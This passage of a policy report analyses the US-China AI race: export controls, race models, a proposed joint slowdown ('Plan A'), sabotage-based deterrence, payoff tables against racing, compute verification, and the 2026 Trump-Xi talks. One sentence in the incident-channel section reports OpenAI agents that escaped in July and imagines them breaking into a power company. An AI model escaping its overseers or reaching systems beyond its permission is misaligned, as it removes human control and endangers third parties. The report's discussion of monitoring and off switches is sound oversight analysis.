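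Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, if controls halved Chinese developers' computing power, those developers would work at about 71 percent of their former speed, and a nine-month lead would last almost thirteen months. The extra time would make up for most of a five-month legal delay. This effect would take a while to appear, however, because controls limit new purchases and leave China with the chips it already has.

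The Trump administration tightened its controls in November, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that values its lead for this reason may not want to give up part of it for safety.

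Controls could also make the rivalry worse. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. If, for example, controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. IFP is more hopeful, arguing that a longer lead gives the United States leverage as well as time. But leverage works only if the United States would relax some controls in return for an agreement. Controls give China no reason to agree if they will stay in place whatever it does.

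### A pause first, then a deal

The AI Futures Project would start by using the US lead to pause AI research and development. Lifland wants the pause as soon as possible, to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", and then wants the United States to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, and try to slow China down as well.

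The AI Futures Project's preferred deal is Plan A, which it set out in July 2026 in the scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act together. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, who wants the development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The group's launch post presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

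Plan A would require major commitments from both governments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the scenario, they would jointly control new AI chips, know where the existing ones are, and audit each other's data centres. All AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier. The two governments would also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could presumably destroy the other's AI chips if it broke the deal.

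Plan A therefore gives up the lead altogether. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal under which neither country has to worry that the other will cut corners and race ahead. If the deal worked, developers could be level with one another and still take years over the last steps. Public research would also remove much of the reward for getting ahead, as it does in Gan's model.

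If the deal collapsed, however, dozens of companies would be equally advanced with no agreed limit on their speed, which is close to the worst starting point in the race models. The threat to each side's chips has to be strong enough to prevent a collapse for more than a decade, through several changes of government.

The fallback is Plan B, which Timewell summarises in *What Is AI 2040?* as sabotaging China's programme and spending the lead on safety. Timewell also lists Plan C, in which the leading laboratory spends part of its lead on safety; Plan D, in which everyone keeps racing; and Plan S, which would stop frontier development indefinitely. Lifland would accept either Plan A or Plan S as the result of the talks.

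Plan B depends on the United States having a lead, which the opening pause shrinks. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and the talks fail after eight months. It then has four months left to spend on safety, plus whatever time it gains by slowing China down. A Chinese government that wanted to win could drag out the talks to shrink that lead, so the United States would need to set a deadline and be willing to keep it.

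Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", would keep the lead and negotiate while ahead. Lifland thinks that keeping the risk very small takes many more years than any American lead could provide, so the lead is worth giving up to get an agreement. They disagree partly about China. If its leaders would agree to slow down only because they expected to lose, a pause would weaken the American position. If they hold back from an agreement mainly because they think the United States is bent on winning, a pause that gave up some of the American lead might persuade them otherwise, if they could see that American companies had stopped.

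### Threatening to sabotage dangerous projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They would begin covertly, move to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects this, none has much reason to begin such a project.

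The threat of sabotage could protect the safety margin when a lead can't. A country two years behind in AI can still cut a data centre's power supply, so the leader gains little by rushing to build AGI. Neither side needs to trust the other or sign an agreement.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that a strategy of sabotage is worth studying, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed close, but finds it unclear whether states should adopt it in most circumstances. Sabotage can wreck a data centre without stopping progress in algorithms and chips. As these improve, developers will need less hardware to reach a dangerous level of capability, and eventually they may be able to spread the work over many small sites.

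MIRI's researchers point out that the threat also depends on AI projects being secure enough to keep terrorists out, yet open enough for rival states to see what they are doing and interfere. Even in wartime, few cyberattacks have done severe, well-aimed damage. If frontier projects used AI to fix their own security flaws, a rival might have no option but missiles, and it might target the wrong building. Both governments would also need to agree on which projects are too dangerous to allow. A government that doesn't believe in the threat, or thinks its own project is harmless, will carry on until someone attacks it.

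A threat of sabotage can lead a project to shorten its last training steps. Suppose these steps take three months at full speed and five with proper testing, and a rival needs four months from the first visible sign to recognise the danger and act. The project would finish a month before the attack if it skipped the testing, but doing the testing would give the rival time to destroy it. The threat encourages care only if the rival can act before the project could finish at full speed.

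### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in a country's interest even if it cares only about itself. They set out the usual view of the race as a table of payoffs and then change two of the numbers. The payoffs below are for one country, with the usual view first and their revision second:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
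|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, still 3 | 0, still 0 |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

They assign a lower value to a race between the two countries because it makes catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war. They also assign a lower value to one country racing alone because it may need to be many steps ahead before it can dominate anyone, and its rivals can steal its models or attack its data centres before it gets that far. A very fast takeoff might create a big enough lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own systems.

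With the revised numbers, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country's own choice changes what its rival does. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did, and would race with probability q if the United States held back. Racing is then worth 1 to the United States and holding back is worth 3 × (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is below two thirds. The payoffs represent only the order of the outcomes, so two thirds isn't an estimate of the real threshold, but the example shows that holding back can be the better choice even if the rival may well race anyway.

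Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention, but set aside, the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. If that makes a race between both countries worth less than zero, holding back is at least as good as racing, whatever the rival does.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a country races because it believes superintelligence would give the winner power over everyone else. If that is true, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it finishes, and whoever controls the project at home might use it against their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China have a trust problem, since each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other was doing the same.

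China may race to AGI whatever the United States does, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this isn't certain, so they take no position on what to do against a rival that is certain to race. In 2025 they saw little sign of a national race to AGI on either side, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The Soviet biological weapons project showed that public evidence can't rule out a secret programme. The same paper quotes Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which gives Chinese leaders a reason to start a race if they haven't already.

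### What each side would have to check

Both a negotiated slowdown and a policy of mutual restraint depend on whether each country can tell what the other is doing. Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and the data centres that house them are large and use a lot of electricity, so satellites and spies can find most of these sites. Counting the chips inside is harder, particularly if a country makes its own or smuggles them in.

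Inspectors who know where the chips are may still not know what they are being used for, since the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run experiments. Inspectors might have the chips keep records of their work, then repeat small samples of that work to check the records. A developer would worry that foreign inspectors could learn its methods this way, so the equipment would have to confirm that the developer was following the rules without revealing much else.

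Internal use is the hardest to check because, from outside, a copy of a model writing code for a bank looks much the same as one writing code for its successor. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a model helps with research would govern this kind of use. American evaluators working inside Anthropic could check compliance, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access, and Chinese companies would be just as reluctant to admit Americans.

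Much of the technology for such checks isn't ready. IFP recommends that a US government agency and the industry form a consortium to build prototypes, set up hardware for testing them, and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the other country's help. An agreement that depended on counting large data centres could start sooner than one that limited what researchers do inside them.

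How good the checks must be depends on how long the agreement has to last. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a secret project can get surprisingly far with few chips:

| Share of a country's chips in the secret project | Speed compared with using all of them | Progress in ten years, in years of full-speed work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1 |
| 4% | 20% | 2 |
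| 10% | 32% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 50% | 5 |

These figures are rough. They leave out any growth in the number of chips, and a project with 1 percent of the chips might be too small to train a frontier model. But Plan A would make all legitimate research public, and a secret project could use it. Inspectors don't have to prevent every breach. If they found the project with 4 percent of the chips within a year, it would have gained about two and a half months of full-speed progress, which the other country might be able to make up.

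MIRI's researchers recommend building the means to monitor and stop AI development before anyone decides whether to use them. They call this an off switch and argue that even people who doubt AI will escape human control should want one. IFP similarly wants the United States to use its official talks with China to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

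### The talks of autumn 2026

Those talks began with a meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington in late September. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published eleven days before the results came out, noted that fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

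The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack, and a quick explanation could have calmed them. But a government may prefer to hide an incident that makes its developers look careless. Neither side learns from the channel how fast the other is progressing, so it does little to help the leading developer judge whether it can safely wait.

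The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is direct evidence that rivalry discourages restraint by governments as well as companies. It isn't conclusive, because Trump might oppose guardrails even without a rival. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control.

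On November 10 Bessent said he expected the dialogue to go further, with the two countries exchanging their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology. Shared tests could help the two governments recognise the same warning signs, which they would need to do before agreeing on when to stop, though the tests wouldn't limit anyone's speed.

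Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and competition over AI wouldn't affect this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge covers the use of AI in war and doesn't limit training. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety but gives no details of the guardrails. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's account doesn't mention a broader agreement.

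*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents held hands and hugged briefly but left their differences over AI chips and export controls unresolved. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, and they expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
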